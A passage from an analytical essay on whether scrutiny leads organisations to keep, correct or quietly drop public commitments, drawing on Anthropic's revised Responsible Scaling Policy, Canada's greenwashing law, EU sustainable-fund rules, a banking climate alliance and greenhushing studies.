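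The same document also describes the limits of this pressure. For the higher tiers, Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to require government help. In terms of the model, the firm could manage the effort ASL-3 required, but no feasible effort would have been enough for the higher tiers. Anthropic restructured the policy before reaching those tiers. It now sets itself public but non-binding goals, which it aims to make ambitious yet achievable, and expects these to work as a forcing function too.

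### What a disclosure law adds

Organisations can let voluntary promises lapse as competition grows. Anthropic (2025) gave this as a reason for endorsing SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and holds them to what they publish. It argued that without the law, competition could increasingly tempt developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic added that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

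Part of this argument is that a law also binds a company's competitors, whereas a company that publishes a framework on its own bears the burden alone. A legal requirement therefore makes the promise more like the reciprocal treaties in the previous section.

The other part depends on the word "quietly". A law that requires publication does not by itself oblige a company to promise anything difficult. It can make a retreat visible, but that helps only if someone is reading and the company faces consequences for retreating. The durability argument also covers only what a company puts in the legal document, and Anthropic kept its voluntary policy separate from the framework it wrote to comply with the law, saying that the two may differ. Anthropic said the law formalised what it and several competitors already did, so endorsing it committed the company to little new.

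Under Grossman's assumptions, unravelling means that a disclosure law adds nothing to a law against lying, because sellers disclose everything anyway. The argument for a disclosure law therefore depends on some of those assumptions failing. The salad dressing study suggests that some do, but it also weakens the claim that readers will punish silence on their own. Sellers who must disclose whatever they find may also choose to find out less, according to theoretical work by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell, cited by Dranove and Jin. A drug company, for instance, might run fewer studies of side effects.

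### What to look for

If checking makes commitments hold, organisations under scrutiny should keep their wording stable or tighten it, and similar organisations that nobody checks should quietly delete commitments more often. The difference should be largest for precise promises, the ones organisations would weaken most if the opposing view were right. Organisations should also start spending more on keeping their promises soon after a check begins to matter. Dranove and Jin review several studies in which sellers improved after disclosure began, but organisations can behave better whether they strengthen or weaken their wording.

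The effort argument leads to a narrower prediction, that checked organisations should retain promises they can fulfil with tolerable effort and drop the rest. The same check could therefore strengthen one clause of a document and lead to the removal of another. To test this, a researcher would need an estimate of the effort each clause requires, made before the organisation decided which ones to drop.

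Quiet deletions are also much easier to miss where nobody is checking. If a company under scrutiny drops a target, newspapers may report it within days, while an unwatched company's old report goes offline unnoticed. A count of known retreats would then make checking look harmful even if it were preventing retreats. For a fair comparison, someone has to collect the old documents of both watched and unwatched companies and search them equally carefully.

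## The case that rewording is correction or a response to rivals

The first two views differ on how checking affects a promise. On a third view, checking is often incidental, because organisations have other reasons to change what they promised. They make promises before they know what keeping them will involve, and some turn out to be mistakes. Others make sense only while competitors and governments behave as expected. If the paper company's engineers find that no boiler on the market can deliver a 50% cut, the company should say so and promise 30%, whether or not an auditor is checking.

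*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is the fullest statement of this view. It defends Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety framework. An earlier version had described the framework as Anthropic's "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The revision removed that language and turned several of the strongest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the revision, so he knows the old policy first-hand. He also works for the company and, as a commenter under his post pointed out, stands to gain from its success through his marriage.

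### Ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky agrees that a published goal can force a company to act, but thinks it does so only when the staff believe they can reach it. He compares the company to a runner, who will do better by chasing a personal record than a world record.

Karnofsky's example of a good goal is resistance to jailbreaks. Meeting it required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Someone had to build classifiers into the products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decide on requests for exemptions. He believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something like the framework, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

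Security went less well. Some staff thought the ASL-3 standard had to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others read it more loosely, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that version without some of its main new measures. The sense of urgency disappeared for the tiers above ASL-3. Staff could gamble on efforts that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He blames this on people having set the goals by asking what would make the risk low rather than what a company could do.

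Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, agrees that the higher goals were out of reach, but says this was obvious from the start. In his replies to Karnofsky, he says he repeatedly told Anthropic staff that no company could soon secure its models against state-backed hackers, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. He says they dismissed him as too inexperienced in computer security.

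Karnofsky's account partly supports Habryka. He writes that he too thought security against states was unachievable if powerful AI arrived soon. He favoured the goal anyway, because he wanted agreement that it was desirable and expected companies to work something out later. He was surprised that people came to see the frameworks as hard promises that were very difficult to revise. He wasn't at Anthropic when it made the promise, and its staff may have believed in it. Still, the claim that the company learned from experience is weaker for this goal than for the others, since at least one person who promoted the goal already doubted it was achievable.

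### What one company can do in time

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from states by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company would probably achieve little in what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can't make a good case that the risk is low but has no compelling evidence that it is high. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other efforts, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this position would be warning of a danger it could not demonstrate. Karnofsky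 expects it would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

The commenter aysja draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that if nobody can measure the risk, no company knows whether it is acting safely, which is a reason for more caution. Karnofsky replies that stricter commitments are not always less reckless, and that he expects the new policy to reduce risk more.

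Both policies treat the tests as too weak to settle whether a model is dangerous, but they differ on what a company should do while it doesn't know. The old policy leaned towards holding back, and Anthropic applied it that way in May 2025. The new one leaves more room to proceed. The revision therefore changes how much doubt the company will tolerate, which is more than fixing a technical fault in the thresholds.

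### When an honest finding costs too much

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's policy created "the wrong incentives". If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required it to slow down or pause alone. He says this could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic while doing the public little good. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

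To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company loses 120 if outsiders discover that it failed to declare a crossed threshold. The table shows how likely a crossing must be before the company does better to declare one.

| Cost of declaring | If outsiders discover half of all failures to declare | If they discover every failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (affordable safeguards) | 8% | 4% |
| 50 (a long delay) | 83% | 42% |
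| 100 (a pause) | Never | 83% |

In the first row, the company can be cautious and declare a crossing that is merely possible. ASL-3 was roughly like this, since Anthropic could bear the burden and acted while still unsure. In the last row, a company that expects outsiders to discover only half of all failures would not declare a crossing even if it were certain of one. So the more a company has promised to do once a threshold is crossed, the less anyone can trust its own reading of the test.

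This argument partly supports the view that measurement causes retreat. Anthropic had promised to pause if a measurement called for it, the measurement became a source of pressure, and the company dropped the promise. It kept the ASL-3 protections, which were easier to sustain, and the first view also predicts this. The pressure came from Anthropic measuring itself under a rule that penalised an honest answer, rather than from an auditor who might catch it breaking its word. But outside scrutiny still mattered, even in this case, which the argument's defender knows best, because without it the company could have ignored its rule with few consequences.

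Aysja's objection is that a company tempted to understate a danger when the truth would hurt its business should not be governing itself. Removing the consequence makes honest reports easier to write, but the commercial pressure to release the model remains. Karnofsky replies that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and that people often feel pressure not to admit they were wrong. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that dropping the consequence was the right remedy, since Anthropic could in principle have kept it and let someone else judge the tests. Karnofsky considers outside review too untried to rely on yet, partly because few potential reviewers are free of ties to the company.

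### People who relied on the promise

Habryka mainly objects that Anthropic encouraged people to treat the policy as binding. He says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that it tied the company to the mast. In one public exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing what the text required, not promising that it would stay the same. Habryka compares this to a website that assures a user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them.

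Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in such complaints, but he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of those promises. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concedes more. He says the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they now are, and he calls this poor judgement, including on his own part.

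Habryka also argues that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Karnofsky says that revising the policy was far from easy, since he began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year. That difficulty was real, but it all came from inside the company, and nobody who had relied on the promise had a say.

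Habryka calls Anthropic's old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, would rather the company announce the change openly than break the policy silently later. But both argue that a company that breaks its word for good reasons should still face consequences for having given it. A rewording can therefore be both a correction and a broken promise. Mowshowitz adds that public anger was the only thing enforcing the policy, so a company that cites the anger as a reason to stop making commitments is objecting to the enforcement itself. Enforcement matters in the earlier model because a firm that faces no penalty promises the maximum, and readers learn nothing from its promise.

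### Why two GovAI researchers changed their minds

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were at first rather negative. They worried that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have shown credibly that the company took the danger seriously, in a way that a published report admitting high risk would not.

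They became more positive after comparing three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer other measures. They preferred the third option because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, existing safeguards stayed in place, and they valued the new public goals and risk reports.

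Their comparison leaves out narrower promises, such as a pause of fixed length or one that applies only while the company has a clear lead. Williams and Freund do say that Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. They also worry that Anthropic would largely assess its own work, and that other developers would copy the weaker promises without the added openness.

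### When a rival's conduct is a good reason

Anthropic's representatives have stressed different causes for the revision. Firstpost reports a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Karnofsky says the revision was mainly about design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were already known. If competition was the reason, Anthropic should restore the promise once its rivals accept a similar one, but it need not do so if the design was at fault.

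The argument from competition is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, someone less careful will create the same danger anyway. This argument is weaker the further behind the rivals are. If a company pauses for a year and a rival releases an equally dangerous model after three months, the pause delays the danger by three months. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the pause delays it by the full year. A leading company therefore has a weaker case for citing its rivals' conduct than a company in the middle of the field.

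The old escape clause partly reflected this. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small, and it promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Under the revised policy, Anthropic instead begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if other developers do, or if it has a clear lead.

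The condition was in the text from the start, but readers could easily think it was meant only for emergencies. "If your commitment is conditional on the actions of others, you should say that," Mowshowitz writes. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally. A company that puts its promise in the summary and the condition in a footnote gets credit for the promise while remaining free to use the condition. If Anthropic had stated the condition prominently, it would have gained less goodwill in 2023 but also lost less in 2026.

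A conditional promise might also have influenced the rivals. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, each gains by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all held back. A developer that offers to hold back if the others do is then offering them something they want. Karnofsky doesn't think the AI industry is like this, because some companies near the front would see a rival's pause simply as an opportunity. Another commenter objects that the policy never got a fair test. As with nuclear deterrence, a threat or promise changes what others do only if they expect its author to carry it out even when doing so has become harmful. A believable promise might therefore have slowed the race, even though a pause looks useless once the race is under way.

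Events later in 2026 offer a partial test. In September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in AI capabilities (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he proposed legislation. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, it would block models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This is close to the old if-then promise, applied to every developer. It also partly answers Williams and Freund, who had said that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed the call. A company that only wanted to escape the constraint would have little reason to ask for a law imposing it, though a leading company may also benefit from rules that hold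 back those behind it.

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, on its own and without an incident prompting it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling this very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition evidently allowed some unilateral restraint, though perhaps not enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks international coordination would probably be needed too.

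### Telling a correction from a retreat

Timing can help distinguish a correction, which should follow new knowledge, from a retreat, which is more likely when the promise is about to become difficult to keep. At Anthropic the knowledge and the difficulty came close together, because the company learned how hard the higher tiers were by preparing for them. Karnofsky began arguing for the change three months before the ASL-3 safeguards came into force, and the company acted before it reached the higher levels, both of which count in its favour. Anthropic also says it could have defined the safeguards for those levels so that compliance was easy, but chose not to because this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Doing so would have drawn much less attention than revising the promise. But because Anthropic revised the promise before anything triggered it, nobody will know whether the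 company would have kept it.

An organisation's reasons for changing a commitment are more informative if it gives them in advance, because outsiders can then check whether the stated conditions have been met. Anthropic's old policy listed one such reason, a rival's failure to match its safeguards, but Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking that clause. Karnofsky feared that invoking it would alarm nobody and would teach other developers to scrap their commitments whenever they became inconvenient. He may be right, but a general rewrite gave outsiders no agreed conditions to check.

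It also matters whether the organisation replaces the lost clause with a demanding one. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the costs are comparable. Neither promise would require it to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that it could build AI safely, but outsiders cannot check what it believes. The training delay was more demanding than any of these statements, but it was a single decision that the company has not promised to repeat. The case for correction would be much stronger if Anthropic wrote the standard behind that delay into its policy, along with what it must achieve before training resumes.

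## Whether scrutiny caused companies to retreat from climate pledges

Lawmakers and regulators have tightened the rules on climate claims several times since 2022, each time on a known date. If scrutiny makes companies promise less, the companies a rule covers should cut back their pledges around that date, and similar companies it doesn't cover should not. This is only a rough test, because elections, energy prices and investors' preferences can also affect pledges while a rule takes effect. It also matters whether a company deleted a claim it could never support, which corrects a mistake, or abandoned a plan it was carrying out, which gives up a real aim.

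### Canada's greenwashing law

Bill C-59, which became law on 20 June 2024, amended Canada's Competition Act so that companies had to be able to prove their environmental claims. Claims about a whole business, rather than a single product, had to rest on an internationally recognised methodology. In *Bill C-59*, a briefing note from the Institute for Sustainable Finance, Sood (2025) puts the maximum penalty at C$10 million for a first violation, three times the benefit gained from the deception or, if that benefit cannot be calculated, 3% of global annual revenue.

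From 2015 until the new law, the Competition Bureau, which investigates such cases, had intervened over environmental claims only twice. The law also allowed private parties, such as campaign groups, to apply for permission to bring cases before the Competition Tribunal from 20 June 2025, according to Blakes' *Competition Bureau releases guidelines on environmental claims* (2025). The chance and size of a penalty therefore both rose sharply. Most Canadian companies had no duty to publish environmental information, so they could avoid the new risk by saying nothing.

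The Pathways Alliance did so at once, emptying its website and social media accounts in June 2024. Its six members operated about 95% of Canada's oil sands production. Pathways Alliance's *New president appointed to advance responsible development* records that they had promised to cut their emissions by 22 million tonnes a year by 2030 and to reach net zero by 2050. CTV News' *Pathways Alliance oilsands group removes all website, social media content* reports that the group had spent millions of dollars on a national publicity campaign. In the notice it left behind, Pathways Alliance (2024) called the removal "a direct consequence of the new legislation" and denied that it doubted the accuracy of what it had published. The six companies also took down their sustainability reports.

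The group wanted the law repealed, so its explanation is not independent evidence. The timing is better evidence, because it is hard to think of another event that would have led six competitors to delete their reports at the same moment.

Sood counted at least 34 companies on the S&P/TSX Composite, Canada's main share index, that had removed environmental disclosures or added disclaimers to them by September 2024. They made up 15% of the index, and most were in energy. A lawyer at KPMG Law, quoted in CBA National's *From greenwashing to greenhushing*, said the "vast majority" of companies had removed or significantly revised their disclosures. He advises energy companies on this law, so he probably sees the most worried firms and has an interest in the subject seeming urgent. Sood's count is the better guide, although it combines deletions with disclaimers, which leave the promise in place,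 and has no baseline for how many companies edit such pages in an ordinary summer. Five large Canadian banks were founding contributors to Sood's institute.

Some companies may also have gone silent to lobby against the law. The mining, oil and gas sector sent more responses to the Bureau's consultation on the law than any other sector, and Sood suspects that employees in some sectors worked from a shared template. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute's *Canada's Greenwashing Amendment* (2025) then cited the law's "dramatic silencing effect" as a reason to repeal it. Pathways withdrew its promise with a public notice blaming Parliament, whereas a company that only feared being caught would want to do so quietly.

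The case of the Royal Bank of Canada is less clear. In 2025, the year its goal of C$500 billion in sustainable finance was due, the bank dropped the goal and blamed the Competition Act for limiting what it could report. Outsiders could then no longer easily learn whether the bank had met it. The bank is one of those that back Sood's institute, but even Sood leaves open whether its concern about the Act was well founded. Canadian banks were also leaving an international climate alliance around then, for reasons that had started in the United States.

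### What the oil sands companies promised next

The Pathways website returned about a month later with different wording, and a further version of the promise followed in 2026.

| Date | What the companies said they would do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | Cut emissions by 22 million tonnes a year, then reach net zero | 2030 and 2050 |
| July 2024 | Pursue "emissions efficiencies" | None |
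| July 2026 | Cut 6 million tonnes a year through carbon capture | Start of 2035 |
| July 2026 | Cut a further 5 million tonnes a year, then 5 million more | 2040 and 2045 |

The July 2024 version is a clear case of blurring. Pembina Institute's *Greenwashing legislation has resulted in less talk from Pathways* takes "efficiencies" to mean emissions per barrel, which can fall while total emissions rise. Pembina, which campaigns for cleaner energy, says the oil sands' total emissions have grown 142% since 2005.

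The Pembina Institute also doubts that the companies gave up much. Carbon capture was supposed to deliver about half of the 22 million tonnes, but when Pathways deleted its website content, the institute noted that the group had made no final investment decision on any carbon capture project, despite large public subsidies. It considered the reduced website a more accurate picture of what Pathways did. In *Canada’s Competition Act amendments* (2025), Pathways Alliance maintains that the law changed neither its intentions nor its work. Both sides think the deletion had little effect on what the companies were doing, though they disagree about nearly everything else.

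The government then softened the law, which offers a second test. Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *Budget 2025* quotes the government's view that the provisions had "created investment uncertainty" and in some cases slowed or reversed environmental efforts. The amendments, which took effect on 26 March 2026, removed the requirement for a recognised methodology and stopped private parties from using the rule on business-wide claims (Osler, 2026). Private parties could still bring claims under the Act's general ban on misleading statements. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Bill C-15 proposes amendments to Competition Act* (2025) noted that private parties had not yet brought any greenwashing cases. The companies had been reacting to an expected penalty, which is how a threat works in the models described earlier.

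If the law had been the only obstacle, the companies should have restored their old pledge. Instead their group, by then renamed the Oil Sands Alliance, signed an agreement with Canada and Alberta in July 2026. Under the terms in the Government of Canada's *Advancing emissions reductions and expanded export capacity* (2026), the first cut is about a quarter the size of the one they first pledged and comes about five years later. Even the full cut of 16 million tonnes, due by 2045, is less than they had promised for 2030.

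The law probably determined when the pledge disappeared, but the pledge was already failing, and its old deadline was probably out of reach under any law. In *Canada’s oil producers target late 2027 for Pathways carbon capture decision*, Stephenson (2026) reports that the companies now expect to decide on the investment in late 2027. Under the agreement, the shared pipelines and storage are not expected to operate until 2032. Cost is a plausible reason for the delay. In *‘Big Challenges’ Remain as Oilsands Majors, Ottawa and Alberta Step Up Talks*, Potkins (2026) quotes the alliance's head calling costs that foreign competitors don't bear "a competitive disadvantage".

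The new promise is smaller but carries penalties. Alberta's carbon pricing system sets each facility a limit on emissions intensity that tightens every year. The limit will tighten by 1% a year instead of 2% for companies that deliver their share of the 6 million tonnes, and faster for those that fall behind on the later cuts. The parties planned to write each company's obligations into binding contracts. As with the treaties discussed earlier, the companies receive benefits in return, including support for a new export pipeline and for higher production. Because of the higher production, total emissions could rise even if every promised project works.

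Some investors are unsure whether companies that stopped discussing their climate targets still hold them. The Canada Climate Law Initiative (2025) describes a complaint that the oil company Cenovus misled investors by neither affirming nor retracting its net-zero target after withdrawing its climate disclosures.

### European funds that gave up a label

The European Union's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation has sorted investment funds into three categories since 2021. Article 9 funds have sustainable investment as their objective, Article 8 funds only have to promote some environmental or social characteristics, and Article 6 covers the rest. The categories were meant for disclosure, but fund managers used them as marketing labels. In 2022 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, drew attention to guidance that Article 9 funds should hold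 almost only sustainable investments. More detailed disclosure rules took effect in January 2023.

Managers moved 41 funds from Article 9 to Article 8 in the third quarter of 2022 and 307 in the fourth, according to figures from the data firm Morningstar reproduced by the fund industry body EFAMA. Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q4 2022* (2023) values those 307 funds at €175 billion, or 40% of the Article 9 category. Managers moved another €99 billion in January 2023, according to Morningstar's *ESG fund downgrade accelerates* (2023).

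A more than sevenfold jump in the quarter before the new rules is strong evidence that regulation was responsible. Morningstar reports that money was still flowing into sustainable funds in Europe, which is evidence against falling demand as the cause. Article 8 funds took in €25.4 billion in early 2023, more than double the previous quarter. *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q1 2023* (2023) attributes Article 9 funds' weak inflows in the same period largely to the reclassifications that followed ESMA's clarification.

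It is less clear whether managers feared a strict rule or an unclear one. One manager quoted in Morningstar's *Article 8 funds shed another €28.7bn* complained that the idea of a sustainable investment was "still subject to various interpretation", and said it had reviewed its classifications before the detailed rules arrived. Such a manager might give up a label that its fund deserved. A clearer definition would have prevented that, but it would not have helped a fund whose holdings fell well short of the definition.

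The counts do not separate these two groups, and a fund could give up the label without changing what it owned. In September 2022, about 18% of Article 9 assets were in funds that tracked EU climate benchmarks. If such a fund moves to Article 8 and keeps tracking the same index, it still holds the same shares, but its investors lose a constraint on what the manager may do later. A fund that never met the Article 9 standard stopped making a misleading claim when it moved.

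### Funds that changed their names

On 14 May 2024 ESMA published guidelines on fund names that use words such as "sustainable" or "ESG" (environmental, social and governance). To keep such a word in its name, a fund had to invest at least 80% of its assets in line with the stated aim. For many of the words, it also had to exclude companies that earned more than a set share of their revenue from fossil fuels. Existing funds had until May 2025 to comply.

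Funds had been able to use these words without committing to much. The share of EU retail funds using them rose from 5% in 2019 to 15% by mid-2024 (ESMA, 2025). Amzallag, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) found in *Fund names* that adding one attracted extra money, and that environmental words attracted the most.

ESMA later studied 924 funds whose managers had notified shareholders of changes. ESG Today's *Two-thirds of ESG Funds Change Names* reports that 64% had changed their names. Of those, 61% (about 360 funds) removed every ESG term, and 21% (about 125) switched to a term with easier conditions, such as from "Sustainable" to "ESG". Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA TRV risk analysis* (2025) reports that about half of the 360 adopted an alternative term instead. Some of their managers may have wanted to keep the appeal of the old name without its new obligations, which would be another form of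 blurring.

Many funds also tightened their promises. Agence Europe's *Guidelines on fund names have helped reduce greenwashing, ESMA concludes in report* says that 56% updated their investment policies, mostly by adding fossil-fuel exclusions. Since 64% and 56% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the funds must have done both. ESMA also found that less ambitious funds tended to drop the words, while more committed funds made their portfolios greener faster than other funds. This split matches the effort argument's prediction that organisations keep the promises they can fulfil with tolerable effort and drop the others.

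Most of the dropped names look like corrections. *Esma ESG rules prompt fund name changes* (Mitra, 2025) reports that Morningstar's analysts examined 132 funds and found that most had kept the same strategy. If a fund stops calling itself sustainable but keeps the same holdings, the main effect is that investors have less reason to misjudge it. However, ESMA was assessing its own guidelines, and it drew its sample from the notices of 25 large managers. That sample leaves out funds that already complied and had nothing to announce, so the share of all ESG funds that retreated must be lower than these figures suggest.

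American hostility to ESG investing is the main alternative explanation. It might have led some managers to drop the words anyway, but it does not explain why others kept them and added exclusions, or why some switched to the next less demanding term.

### The banks that left an alliance

Banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021, with UN backing, to cut the emissions they financed. According to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025), the alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak and began losing them in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. ESG Dive (2025) reports that US banks left first, followed by banks in Canada and elsewhere. Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

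In April 2025 the alliance gave banks more flexibility in setting climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). On 27 August its steering group asked members to vote on replacing the alliance with guidance, which UNEP FI (2025) presented as the best way to keep supporting banks. The alliance closed on 3 October.

Politics explains this sequence better than verification does. The exits clustered by country and followed an election, and no new check on the banks' targets began then. If demanding targets had been the main problem, looser ones should have helped keep members, though many of the largest banks had already left by April. Campaigners who accuse a bank of greenwash want it to do what it promised. These lawmakers instead objected to the banks making a joint promise at all, which gave banks a reason to withdraw even from promises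 they could easily keep.

A bank can leave an alliance and keep its own climate policies, but those were weak too. The TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) used 77 indicators to assess banks and found "little progress or weakened action". None of the banks had committed to stop all activities dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity, so the alliance had apparently never secured the promises that would have cost its members most.

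### Companies that ask for a check

Companies that ask SBTi to validate their targets against its science-based criteria are volunteering for scrutiny. If scrutiny made companies cautious, these companies might set easier targets than before.

Companies that adopted science-based targets set more ambitious targets and invested more in cutting emissions, rather than retreating, according to the UCSB Bren School's summary of Freiberg, Grewal and Serafeim (2021). Grewal suggests that outside standards can make a company's promises more credible, whereas managers keep some influence over the targets when a company uses its own standards.

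Diligent companies may be the ones that volunteer. Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025) point out in *The Impact of Carbon Targets* that Freiberg and colleagues also found many adopters had better carbon records before they adopted these targets. The same self-selection could explain SBTi's own finding that adopters cut emissions more between 2015 and 2021. Validation may have made the targets harder, or companies that already had ambitious plans may have sought validation.

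An approved target can also require little new effort, even if it is consistent with climate science. Sun and colleagues cite research by Giesekam and others which found that companies met many science-based targets within the year of approval. Suppose the paper company emitted 1,000,000 tonnes in its base year and has already fallen to 720,000 when SBTi approves a target of a 30% cut. It then has to cut only another 20,000 tonnes.

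A company cannot retreat by having a target below SBTi's minimum approved, so one that finds the criteria too hard has to leave or never submit a target. In 2024 SBTi publicly removed the commitments of companies that had promised to set validated targets and missed its deadline. Some of these companies may have judged the criteria unreachable and others may have been slow, so the number of removals does not show how many companies abandoned their plans. Still, a researcher who studies only approved targets will find high ambition partly because the companies that gave up are missing.

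### Studies of greenhushing

Much of the evidence that companies are keeping quiet about real climate work comes from consultancies, which sell advice on how to talk about it. One such survey of 12 countries, described by TriplePundit, found that 82% of companies in France, which has laws against greenwashing, were staying quiet, while American companies were among the least likely to do so. This fits the idea that legal risk produces silence, but the companies were describing their own behaviour, and countries differ in many other ways. By 2025 American companies had also become quieter, and politics was a large part of the reason. *Why 2025 was the year of greenhushing* (Trellis, 2025) quotes an employee at a large US company who refused to discuss its electric vehicles: "Trump hates EVs. We don't want a target on our backs." The company still ran the vehicles, so its silence did not reflect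 what it was doing.

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) offers a more careful test. It starts from a model in which outsiders want to know whether a company manages its environmental risks well, but can see only how many green initiatives it has. In this model, more publicity brings more scrutiny, which sometimes goes badly even for a well-run company. Badly run companies copy the publicity of well-run ones, so outsiders cannot tell them apart by publicity alone.

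Suppose investigators approve of 80% of well-run companies and 40% of badly run ones. The table applies the paper's formula to three well-run companies with different reputations. The last column gives the best level of publicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Outsiders' initial belief that the company is well run | Belief if scrutiny goes well | Belief if it goes badly | Best level of publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
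| 10% | 18% | 4% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 46% | 13% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 95% | 75% | 0.01 |

Outsiders already think highly of the third company, so good news raises their opinion by 5 points and bad news lowers it by 15. The company does best to say very little. The middle company has the most to gain from being examined. Publicity should therefore rise as companies take on more green initiatives, then fall among those that do the most.

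The paper finds this pattern in data on 1,512 companies worldwide from 2003 to 2022. It also finds that companies with strong reputations begin to hold back at a lower level of activity, which fits Lyon and Maxwell's prediction. But the result is a correlation. The data end before Canada's law and the European name rules, and the study does not compare companies before and after a particular rule. It supports the idea that fear for their reputation can silence good performers, but it does not show how much of that fear comes from regulators.

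### How much the dates prove

The edits in Canada and in both European fund cases came so close to the rule that it almost certainly determined their timing. It is harder to show that the rule caused the whole retreat, because a company that already expects to miss a pledge can use a new law as an occasion to drop it. The oil sands pledge looks like an example. The argument for causation is stronger in the fund cases, because so many managers had to decide by the same deadline and their choices followed the structure of the rule. The argument is weak for the Royal Bank, and the timing of the banking alliance's retreat suggests that politics caused it.

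None of these counts includes a proper comparison group, but researchers could build one. Some managers sell nearly identical funds inside and outside the EU. If they removed "sustainable" only from the European version, changing investor tastes would not explain the change well. Researchers could compare Canadian oil companies with American ones in the same way. In *Does mandatory greenhouse gas emissions reporting program deter corporate greenwashing?*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) take this approach to a US rule on reporting emissions, using 2,731 listed companies from 2007 to 2022. They study greenwashing, however, which a company can reduce either by doing more or by claiming less.

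The rules also differ from the kind of checking that the two opposing views are about. Canada's law penalised claims that a company could not support when it made them, the European rules set conditions for using a label, and SBTi approves a target at the start. None of them involved checking later whether a company had kept its promise. The dated evidence therefore shows fairly well that companies retreat when their wording creates a legal risk, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they would retreat from having their results measured.

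## What hospital quality reporting shows when others write the measures

Regulators and raters have measured and published hospitals' results for decades, a kind of check that the climate cases mostly lacked. But hospitals rarely write the standards. The Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit, grades hospitals' safety from A to F. An outside panel of patient-safety experts chooses the measures and decides how much each one counts, according to Leapfrog's *About the Grade*.

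A hospital that expects a bad mark can still stop supplying data, avoid the patients most likely to worsen its figures, or lobby to change what is counted. If measurement puts pressure on hospitals, most of the evidence should therefore appear in which hospitals report, which patients they treat and how the measurer defines a case.

### Insurers that stopped publishing their scores

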